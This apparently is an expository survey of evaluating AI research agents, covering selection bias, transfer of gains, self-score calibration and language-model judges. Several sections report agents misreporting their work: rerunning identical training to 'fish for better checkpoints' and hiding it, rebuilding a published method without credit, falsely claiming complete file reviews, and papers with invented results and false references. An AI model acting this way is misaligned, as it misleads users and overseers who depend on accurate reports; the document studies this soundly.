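Training can also damage abilities that the agents were not trying to improve. The winning methods lowered the models' scores on an instruction-following test for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. They still passed the study's capability check, which at these sample sizes detects only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

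### The best of 150 scores

Chen and colleagues compared their agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and proposed 30 training methods for seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each method and ran the training with three seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

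The humans proposed their methods without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from each score and try again. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison of research ability. The geometric mean also put one-shot ideas at a disadvantage. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

The agents' result is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points (2.65 standard errors) too high. The score of the best human idea is biased less, because there were only about four ideas per failure and Chen and colleagues averaged three training runs for each.

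On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the agents' figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the humans' figure averages all their ideas. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea, which means that idea closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap. If the bias were eight points, it would account for around half of the agents' lead over that idea.

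### When a held-out benchmark becomes a validation set

Before running the audits and the tests on larger models, Chen and colleagues took the top few methods on each leaderboard and chose the one with the highest score on the unseen benchmark. They point out that this made the benchmark a validation set, so the chosen method's score on it is biased upwards. The bias should be small with so few methods. Among three equally good methods, the highest score is on average 0.85 standard errors too high, compared with 2.65 among 150.

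The Petri audits are still an independent test, because their results weren't used to choose the methods. The tests on larger models are less independent, since they reuse the same unseen benchmark, and a method chosen because it happened to suit that benchmark may keep some of its advantage. The finding that the top methods beat the untrained models on all ten unseen benchmarks doesn't have this problem, because Chen and colleagues picked those methods by their leaderboard scores alone.

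### Research agents that improve research agents

The question of transfer also applies to research agents themselves. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, had one agent repeatedly rewrite the code of another. They ran each new version on a fixed set of tasks and kept it if its solutions scored higher on hidden data than those of the best version so far. In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749.

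Srikanth and colleagues call it *first-order generalization* when an agent's solutions work on hidden data from the same tasks. *Second-order generalization* means that the improved agent also does better on tasks that played no part in selecting it. The 0.778 is evidence only of the first, and it is biased upwards because it is the highest of up to 100 noisy scores. To test the second, the researchers ran the agents on four other benchmarks:

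| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest performance) | MLE-bench (percentile, 0 to 1) | FML-bench (improvement, %) | WeatherBench 2 (forecast gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Final | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Built by engineers | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The values after ± are standard errors. The final agent beats the original by at least 2.6 standard errors of the difference on every benchmark, so its improvement was not limited to the tasks used to select it. Its lead over the engineers' agent is clear only on ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems. On MLE-bench and FML-bench, their scores are too close to tell which agent is better. On WeatherBench 2, the lead is about two standard errors.

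Three of these benchmarks contain the same general kinds of work as the selection tasks. Only weather forecasting was a new field, and it was a single task with three runs per agent. The final agent found much the same solution in all three runs, while the original agent and the engineers' agent each found a comparable one in at most one run.

The final agent's advantage over the original mostly carried over to other language models. Srikanth and colleagues selected the final agent while it ran on Gemini 3 Flash, but it also outperformed the original with GPT-5.6 Sol. With Claude Fable 5, it outperformed the original on ALE-Bench, but the difference on MLE-bench was within one standard error.

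*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports a similar pattern for *hypothesis-tree refinement*, another way of organizing an agent's search. An agent improved a web-search harness using only BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult search questions, and raised its held-out accuracy from 45.3% to 67.7%. Without further changes, the harness also raised accuracy on two other benchmarks, from 25.5% to 31.5% on one and from 61% to 69% on the other. The second gain could be chance, because the 61% and 69% scores both have error margins of more than six points.

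### Larger problems, larger models and real use

Agents often experiment on small models because each run takes little compute, but a choice that helps a small model can hurt a larger one. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first worked on an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters and ten classes, then on one with 22 million parameters and 100 classes. The agent gained 0.68 percentage points of accuracy on the first classifier by turning off mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, but gained 0.77 points on the second by turning it on. It had carried over its old settings and rechecked them only after a person prompted it.

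Results were more encouraging when ideas from short training runs were tried in a longer one. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected ideas that agents had found in ten-minute training runs of small language models, then ran a new search that combined and modified them. They trained the resulting model for an hour. Its training loss was 2.544, lower than the 2.617 that the reference program reached with the same amount of computation. This shows that the collection as a whole was useful, but not that each idea carried over, because the new search could drop or change any of them.

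Improvements can carry over to larger problems even when the ranking of agents doesn't. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026), four agents improved a factory-scheduling algorithm, and all four versions beat the original on 180 larger test problems. But on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, the GPT agent fell from first place in training to last in testing.

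Further optimization can also make a solution worse on hidden data. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a Kimi K3 agent searching for a formula to fit some data. After 7.3 minutes, its formula scored 0.961 on the development data and 0.593 on hidden data outside the development range, where 1 is a perfect fit. The agent kept optimizing the development score and ended up with a formula that did worse on the hidden data.

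Srikanth and colleagues tested agent-optimized GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one step of a computation on a graphics chip, in conditions close to real use. The agents made kernels faster when timed alone, and the researchers then used those kernels to train complete models. In 55% of 38 tests, a kernel by the original agent was faster alone but in training either crashed or lost more than half of its speed-up. This happened in 32% of tests with the final agent and 39% with the engineers' agent.

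Chen and colleagues used a model closer to production, having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent optimized the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The researchers also did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

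## How agents' own assessments compare with hidden scores

Users without a hidden test set have to rely on the agent's own assessment of its work. In the bird task, an agent might make a *numerical forecast*, such as 74% worst-group accuracy on the hidden test. It might make a *claim of improvement*, for example that its latest change made the classifier better. It might also produce a *write-up* of the method, the experiments and what they mean.

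A grader can compare an agent's forecast of its score with the hidden score. To check a claim of improvement, the grader needs hidden scores from before and after the change. Hidden scores aren't enough to check a write-up, because it can state the right score and give the wrong reason for it. To check the explanation, someone has to read the logs and sometimes rerun the experiments.

### Bias and correlation

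Suppose an agent forecasts its score on four tasks:

| Task | Forecast | Hidden score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | −10 |
| B | 82 | 60 | +22 |
| C | 85 | 40 | +45 |
| D | 78 | 70 | +8 |

The *bias* is the average error, here 16.25 points too high. The *correlation* measures whether higher forecasts go with higher scores. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. If *f* is a forecast, *h* a hidden score, and a bar marks an average,

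*r* = Σ(*f* − f̄)(*h* − h̄) / √(Σ(*f* − f̄)² Σ(*h* − h̄)²).

In the example, *r* is −145/√(26.75 × 1,300), or about −0.8. The agent was most confident about its worst result.

Subtracting 16.25 from every forecast makes the forecasts right on average, but they still rank the tasks in the wrong order. The root mean squared error falls from 25.9 points to 20.1. Guessing the average hidden score, 65, for every task would give a lower error of 18.0.

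Four tasks are far too few for a user to exploit the negative correlation by reversing the order. Two unrelated sets of four normally distributed numbers have a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 22% of the time.

Bias matters most for estimating how good an agent's work is on average. A constant bias doesn't change how several results rank, so correlation matters more for choosing among them.

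### Self-scores on a programming benchmark

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) mainly studies whether agents can estimate and control how long they work, but it also asks them to forecast their scores on ProgramBench. In this benchmark, an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests score the result.

Two of the four agents were instructed in their original prompt to finish by printing a score from 0 to 100, "estimated from your own sense of effort". The other two answered a separate question after finishing. None of the four could see the hidden tests.

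| Agent | When it gave its score | Hidden tests passed | Self-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | At the end of the task | 65.1% | About 20 points too high |
| GPT-5.5 | At the end of the task | 60.5% | About 20 points too high |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | In a separate turn | 82.0% | Consistently too high |
| Claude Opus 5 | In a separate turn | 96.8% | Mostly too low, typically by more than 10 points |

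The self-scores of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 correlated little with their results and were often near 80, even on failed tasks. Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that passed fewer than half the tests. Opus 5 gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

Opus 5 may not be any better than Opus 4.8 at judging its own work. An agent that always answered 85 would look 20 points overconfident if its average score were 65, and 12 points underconfident if it were 97. That is roughly the difference between the two Claude models, so better programs could explain most of the change. Opus 5 also had little room to overrate itself, because its scores were already close to 100. The two models answered at different times, which might have affected their answers too.

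The self-scores were somewhat informative. On a task to rebuild the PHP interpreter, Sol and Opus 5 both recognized that the work had gone badly and gave themselves about 70, but their real scores were 7 and 14.5.

ProgramBench tests programming, so it provides only indirect evidence about machine-learning research. A research agent with a large, clean validation set can forecast its hidden score fairly well by reporting its validation score, although that score is biased upward if the agent used it to select the best candidate. The agent has to rely on its own judgment when it has no such score or when the hidden test uses a different kind of data.

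### Confidence that a result would hold up

Data analysis often has no hidden score because nobody knows the right answer. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared an agent's confidence with the results of repeating the analysis. The agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, received 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether football players with darker skin get more red cards. It answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

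The researchers ran each analysis 100 times with small changes that shouldn't affect the conclusion, such as renaming columns or adding irrelevant ones. They ran it another 100 times after shuffling every column, which removes any real relationship from the data. A supervising agent then read each analysis and its code and estimated how many of 100 repetitions would give a more positive answer.

These estimates had a rank correlation with the actual share of more positive answers of 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. Most fell between 30 and 70, which Rewolinski and colleagues describe as hedging rather than calibrated estimation.

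But hedging was reasonable on the real data. Apart from ties, the actual shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. Well-calibrated estimates with a correlation of 0.34 should have a standard deviation of 0.34 × 29, or about 10 points, so nearly all of them should fall between 30 and 70. On the shuffled data, they should mostly fall between 40 and 60. So the main problem is that the supervisor could tell so little from reading an analysis.

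A single run can easily mislead. Each of the 11 datasets had at least one run that supported a yes, but only five passed both of the study's checks for a stable, well-founded yes. In some analyses of shuffled data, the agent tried several statistical tests and relied on the one with the most favourable result. Agreement between repeated runs doesn't prove a conclusion is right either, since an agent can make the same mistake every time.

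### Claims of improvement in a loop

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested an agent's claims of improvement in a small pilot. The agent repeatedly edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator that the agent could not access counted sign-ups from a fixed group of simulated visitors, based on features such as page size, text length and the number of steps.

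The agent claimed in all 54 cycles that its change would increase sign-ups, but in 56% of them sign-ups stayed the same or fell. Because the claim was the same every time, it gave no information about which changes would work.

These claims were predictions rather than reports of a measurement. In two of the three versions of the experiment, the agent never learned how many visitors had signed up. A research agent that can check its validation score after each change is better able to judge its own work.

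Acting on the claims wasted some of the agent's progress. In one run, its first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 by removing unnecessary steps and adding a clear invitation to sign up. The next three added features that marketers often recommend, such as a customer's testimonial, and sign-ups fell to 91. The loop kept all six changes because the agent had endorsed them. The average results of three runs were:

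| Who decided whether to keep a change | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| The simulator, reporting numbers to the agent | 113.0 | 113.0 |
| The simulator, reporting only yes or no | 110.0 | 110.0 |

The simulator's rule never keeps a harmful change, so the final number is always the highest. The similar results in the last two rows suggest that the agent benefited mainly from having its bad changes undone, not from seeing the numbers. However, three runs are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

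On a second task, the agent could check its own work against five stated requirements, such as including an email field and having exactly three steps. When the loop relied on the agent's verdict, half of the changes it kept still made no progress, so lack of information doesn't fully explain the poor verdicts. A separate language model that checked the requirements accepted none of the useless changes. But the loop counted any edit with a stated rationale as an improvement, so the agent had little opportunity to report that the job was already done.

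### InnovationEval and the reruns missing from the write-ups

InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI, compares agents' write-ups with what happened in their experiments. The agents had to beat a strong existing baseline by inventing a technique for *post-training*, the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text.

The human reference was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol was trained on the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide what to try next.

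*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline on a generous assessment. But Sol's method made training much slower. Only 15% of the gain remained when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task. Even that part seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

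Both agents reported inflated results. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the random differences between them. Their logs show that both recognized this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

In their write-ups, Fable 5 briefly mentioned the reruns for some of its metrics, and Sol did not mention them at all. This makes the results much harder to interpret, because the best score from several identical runs is too high by luck, and readers can correct for that only if they know how many runs there were.

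Owen and Bye say that the write-ups were not directly untrue, but described techniques in detail without making clear that these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. They can't tell how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. In any of these cases, a user would have to check all of the agent's research, which removes some of the benefit of using it.

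Epoch AI also tested two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for the method's name, but never mentioned SDPO or said its method was based on existing work. Someone who saw only the score and the agent's account could easily have mistaken the method for a discovery. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and presented another change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to its score.

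No agent matched SDPO's published result. Fable 5 also fell short in a separate experiment where it had the text of the paper. InnovationEval has so far covered only one human method and a few agents, so it can't show how often agents' write-ups are misleading.

### How often agents overstate what they did

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured overclaiming on simpler work. They asked 12 models to review collections of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs, and to report what they had covered. Each collection was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers then checked the logs to see whether the model had opened every file. Viewing a single line counted as opening a file.

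The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the final report was misleading, either because it falsely claimed a complete review or because it didn't mention the gap:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed to be complete | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
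| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
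| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |

The last three columns are shares of the incomplete reviews. Each model had 100 runs except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the scenarios and had 40.

Grok-4.6 made false statements far less often than the other models, but it usually said nothing about its gaps and admitted them about as often as Fable 5. An audit that counted only false statements would therefore overstate its honesty. Opus 5 admitted gaps most often, yet it falsely claimed a complete review in more than half of its incomplete runs.

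A claim of completeness was therefore weak evidence that a review was complete. There were 409 false claims and 366 complete reviews, so even if every complete review came with such a claim, only 47% of the claims would have been true.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. When the researchers required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents, coverage improved, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

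The study concerns files rather than scores, so its rates may not apply to machine-learning research. But research write-ups contain similar claims about completed work, for example that the agent used three seeds or tuned the baseline as carefully as its own method. Someone with the logs can check them in much the same way.

### When a correction works

A user who has hidden scores for some of an agent's earlier work can try to correct its later forecasts. How well this works depends on whether the forecasts respond to the quality of the work. *AgentTime* has a useful parallel in its forecasts of running time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fit the line

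log *T̂* = α + β log *T*,

where *T̂* is the forecast and *T* the actual time. If β is 1, forecasts grow in proportion to the real time. If β is 0, they don't respond to it at all.

| Agent | Forecast relative to actual time | β | Forecast for a task that takes ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 222 varied tasks | About 3 times | 0.89 | 7.8 times as long |
| GPT-5.5, ProgramBench | 4.1 times | 0.19 | 1.5 times as long |
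| Claude Opus 4.8, ProgramBench | 1.2 times | 0.24 | 1.7 times as long |

Dividing Sol's forecasts by three would make them much more useful. Dividing GPT-5.5's by four would correct their average, but they would still be nearly the same for short and long tasks. Opus 4.8 seems to need almost no correction, but it mostly guessed about an hour and a half, and its runs happened to average 85 minutes. (Sol's tasks ranged from quiz questions to training models, which makes it easier to tell short tasks from long ones.)

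When a user predicts hidden scores from agents' own scores with the best straight-line fit, the typical error is √(1 − *r*²) times the error from always guessing the average hidden score, where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The fit therefore removes only 6% of the error when the correlation is 0.34, and 56% when it is 0.9.

The user also needs enough hidden scores to estimate the correction. If an agent's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, the bias estimated from 16 scores has a standard error of 5 points. The correlation is harder to estimate, because 16 pairs of unrelated numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.26, positive or negative.

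A correction that works for one model's self-scores may also fail for another's. Subtracting 20 points works for Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench, but it would lower Opus 5's self-score from 86 to 66 on a run that actually scored 99.5.

### When self-reports still help

Agents can report accurately when the answer is in their logs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Sol how long its finished runs had taken. Its answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when the log contained timestamps and other clues, and by a factor of 5.38 when it did not. A research agent that copies a score from its log should likewise be more reliable than one that estimates how well it did.

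However, an agent with access to records may still write an incomplete report. The agents in InnovationEval had records of their reruns but disclosed little or nothing about them, and the agents in the file reviews could have checked which files they had opened. The harness can supply such facts without relying on the agent, for example by attaching the number of training runs and all their scores to the write-up.

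An unusually low self-score can also help a user decide what to check first. Sol and Opus 5 scored themselves far too high on the PHP task, but a self-score of 70 from an agent that usually gives itself 86 or more is still a good reason to inspect the run. A high self-score is a much weaker reason to skip inspection, since Sol sometimes gave itself more than 90 on programs that failed most of their tests.

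## How language-model judges compare with hidden scores

A user who doubts an agent's account of its work can have another language model check it. This judge receives some of the agent's work and usually a *rubric*, a list of requirements or qualities to assess. It returns a verdict on each item, and a formula combines the verdicts into a grade. The grade is useful only if it agrees with careful human judgment or with the score from a hidden test.

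### The rubric tree in PaperBench

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. Grading one attempt by hand took an expert tens of hours, so the researchers built a language-model judge to do it.

Each paper has a tree-shaped rubric, written with one of the paper's authors. The root is the whole replication, the branches are the paper's main contributions, and the leaves are requirements narrow enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. The rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, or about 416 per paper. The judge scores each leaf 1 or 0, and every item above the leaves gets the average score of the items directly below it, weighted by importance rather than difficulty.

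Suppose a paper has two contributions, A with weight 3 and B with weight 1. For A, the agent wrote the right code (weight 1) and ran the experiment (weight 1), but the result didn't match the paper (weight 2), so A scores 2/4, or 0.5. The agent did nothing for B. The grade is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0)/4, or 0.375. If the judge had wrongly marked A's result as matching, the grade would have been 0.75. A single mistake usually changes the grade much less in a real rubric, which has far more leaves.

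The judge sees different files for each type of leaf:

| Type of leaf | What it checks | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code looks correct | Source code |
| Execution | The experiment ran | Source code and log |
| Result match | The outcome agrees with the paper | Log and output files, but no source code |

Before grading, the benchmark runs the submission on a new machine, which separates results the code produces from results the agent typed in. The judge then grades one leaf of the rubric at a time. It gets the paper, the whole rubric and the ten files it ranked most relevant, so it can miss evidence in other files.

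Running the code makes a large difference to the grade. In the same harness, OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% on the full benchmark and 43.4% on a cheaper version where the judge only reads the code. o1's two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.48.

### Agreement with human graders

Starace and colleagues tested their judge by grading partial replications of five papers by hand and comparing its verdicts with their own. They report F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the judge's passes that were correct and *R* is the share of true passes that the judge found. Random verdicts had an F1 of 0.49. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 0.83 at $66 per submission, and o1 reached 0.84 at $830.

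An accuracy of 83%, which o3-mini also had, can still distort grades considerably. If the judge is right on 83% of both the passes and the failures, and all leaves have equal weight, a submission that meets a share *s* of the requirements gets

0.83*s* + 0.17(1 − *s*).

A true score of 20% becomes 30%, and a true score of 80% becomes 70%, so errors narrow the gap between weak and strong work. The error rate depends on the submission, however. Several agents scored below 5%, although false passes alone would have given them 17% under this formula. Hopeless attempts may be easier to grade, and the benchmark automatically fails many leaves when an agent leaves out the script that runs its experiments.

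Those figures are from early 2025, and later judges have done better. On research plans, *Idea2Plan* (2025) found an F1 of 0.937 for GPT-5. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tested judges on software designs, *SkillForgeBench* (2026) on how well agents follow written instructions for a skill, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) on plans for experiments. Agreement between two people is a useful comparison, because a judge can hardly agree with both of them if they disagree with each other:

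| Source | Measure | Judge and human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SLR-Eval* | Same verdict | 89.9% | 89.6% |
| *SkillForgeBench* | Same verdict | 96.4% and 96.6% | – |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | Rank correlation | 0.59 and 0.72 | 0.65 |

In *SLR-Eval*, a majority vote of nine judgments matched the humans on 95.8% of the items where both humans agreed. Many of the disagreements on other items are therefore probably about requirements that people also read differently.

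None of these three benchmarks grades finished machine-learning research. Good agreement with one group of human graders also may not carry over to another, so an agreement figure means little without a description of the graders. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's ratings of 1,600 text summaries with human ratings. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers.

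A judge can also be consistent without being right. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of customer-service agents, a judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. Averaging several of the judge's gradings would therefore remove hardly any of its disagreement with the benchmark.

### Lenient judges

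All the judges in *Idea2Plan* were lenient, wrongly passing items more often than they wrongly failed them. Judges also differ in how lenient they are. *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests agents on real researchers' tasks, had a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model grade the same 9,874 items:

| | Qwen: pass | Qwen: fail |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: pass | 8,043 | 67 |
| DeepSeek: fail | 648 | 1,116 |

They agreed on 92.8% of the items. But DeepSeek passed 82.1% of all items and Qwen 88.0%, so two judges with those pass rates would agree on 74.4% by chance. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieved:

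κ = (0.928 − 0.744)/(1 − 0.744) = 0.72.

In nine out of ten disagreements, Qwen passed an item that DeepSeek did not pass. The benchmark has no human verdicts yet, so Qwen could be too lenient or DeepSeek too strict.

The choice of judge can matter even more for whole papers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) checks whether the numbers in papers by AI agents match their sources. On one group of checks, its official judge passed 6 of 30 papers and a second judge passed 12. Repeated gradings by the same judge were nearly identical, so the gap was not noise.

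Even so, different judges ranked agents similarly on both of these benchmarks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on agents that operate phones, and its most accurate judge was right on 90.9% of individual runs. Across 24 agents, the success rates it gave them correlated at 0.97 with those from humans. Judges can thus be good enough to compare agents even if they misjudge many individual pieces of work.

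### Preference for a model's own work

Judges could also favour work by their own model or its relatives, which would change the ranking, but recent measurements show little of this bias. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) had agents build financial spreadsheets. A GPT-6 Astra agent led a Claude Fable 5.1 agent by 11.28 points with a GPT judge and by 11.58 points with a Claude judge, so the Claude judge did not favour the Claude agent.

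In the phone study, a Qwen judge wrongly passed failed runs from its own model family 8.8 percentage points less often than failed runs from other families. A GPT-5 mini judge showed no clear difference. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of models to rate agents' misconduct. Letting judges rate their own model's runs would have changed 6 of 318 final verdicts.

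These tests compare AI systems with one another, so they can't show whether judges prefer AI work to human work, which matters when a benchmark's reference solution comes from people. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), AI judges rated AI-written research ideas as more novel than human-written ones, which is a bias only if the AI ideas were not more novel.

### Papers with and without their code

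A judge can only assess what it sees. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 117 computer-science papers in a setup called ResearchArena. An automated reviewer read only the papers and scored them from 0 to 10. Then the three agents reviewed every paper again with access to the code and logs, checking the reported results against the files and looking up the references. Two of the researchers also audited each paper by hand:

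| Agent | Score, paper only | Score with code and logs | Paper doesn't match files | Paper has false references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

The last two columns come from the human audit. The mismatches included invented results, baselines that the agent never ran, and settings that differed from the code. A reviewer who sees only the paper has almost no way to notice these problems.

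Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09 once reviewers could see the files. These reviewers gave their lowest marks for experimental rigour. The audit found that these marks were low because half of the papers had too little evidence, such as a single small dataset or one random seed.

The reviewers and their instructions changed along with access to the files, so the fall in scores cannot be attributed to access alone. The size of the fall also corresponds only roughly to the number of mismatches found in the audit. Codex had the fewest mismatches and its score fell the least, but Claude Code's score fell as much as Kimi Code's even though it had less than half as many mismatches.

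Zhang, Wang and colleagues calibrated the paper-only reviewer by running it on 200 human submissions to the 2025 ICLR conference. It gave accepted papers an average score of 5.59 and rejected papers 5.34. If the scores are normally distributed, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. Human reviewers' scores showed a gap of 1.52 points between the two groups, though this comparison favours the humans because the conference used their scores to decide which papers to accept. Claude Code's score of 5.45, just above the average for human submissions, is therefore weak evidence that its papers were as good. The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

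### Novelty ratings and hidden-test scores

*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) compared a language-model judge's ratings with measured performance. It turned seven competitions from machine-learning conferences into tasks, gave agents a working baseline, and let them change only the method. It then took the version that did best on development data and ran it on hidden test data. Effectiveness was the percentage of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry that the agent closed. The best agent averaged 9.3%.

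The judge, o1, first described the idea behind each solution, then rated that idea from 1 to 5 on validity, clarity, rigour, generalizability and innovativeness. The rank correlation between innovativeness and effectiveness was −0.06, so the innovativeness rating did not help predict which solutions worked. Whether o1 also saw the code made little difference.

o1 could still be a good judge of novelty despite this, because new ideas often fail and familiar ones often work. On a rainfall task, a GPT-4o agent scored 47.5, the highest result of any agent on any task, probably because similar solutions are easy to find online. A good judge should rate that solution as effective but not innovative.

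Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues found no strong correlation between any of o1's ratings and effectiveness. A novel method need not be effective, but valid and rigorous methods should on average work better than invalid ones. Part of the reason may be that the results varied so little. On one task, six of the seven agent setups had the same best score, −4.9, so there were no differences among those six for a judge to predict.

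Hidden scores can't measure novelty, so testing o1 as a judge of novelty would require independent novelty ratings. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* tests other models this way, using 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts' on any rated quality, and the models often gave nearly identical, middling ratings. Disagreement among experts limits how high this correlation can go. If two experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.4, even a judge that perfectly captured their shared opinion would have a correlation of only √0.4, or about 0.63, with either expert.

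A user who wants original ideas can therefore disregard the −0.06, though there is little evidence that the novelty ratings are reliable. No one should use these ratings to determine which method works best.

### Predicting the score itself

Models do much better when asked to predict the score. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) showed five models a program, its score and a proposed change, and asked for the new score. They compared the predictions with the measured results of 269 changes on eight MLE-bench competitions.

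Claude Opus 5.5 made the best predictions, which had a correlation of 0.7 with the results (*R*² = 0.49). It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. It underestimated large effects, predicting a change of about 1.2 standard deviations when the actual change was 2. Accuracy varied widely between tasks, with an *R*² of 0.94 for toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds. The models showed no preference for their own ideas.

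These results are not directly comparable with o1's ratings because the models are much newer. The test may also have been easier than an agent's usual choice, because half of the changes were meant to make the score worse, while an agent normally chooses among ideas that are all meant to help.

Language models predict the results of experiments better when they have records of past ones. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 predict the gains from changes to how language models are trained and run. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured gains was 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same setting.

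### Saving experiments

An agent can use these predictions to avoid running weak candidates. Foster and colleagues call a model that does this a research preference model. They didn't train it for the purpose, but prompted existing language models to compare two candidates' plans and code in light of earlier results. (*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) does train models, with eight billion parameters, for a similar choice.)

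They tested the method on 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier runs, leaving out near-ties. The correct answer in each pair was the candidate that had reached the higher hidden-test score, either itself or through later versions. Individual models were right 65% to 67% of the time, and a combination of three reached 69%. Letting the model run pilot experiments raised accuracy more, to 79% with five minutes, 83% with 30 minutes and 84% with four hours.

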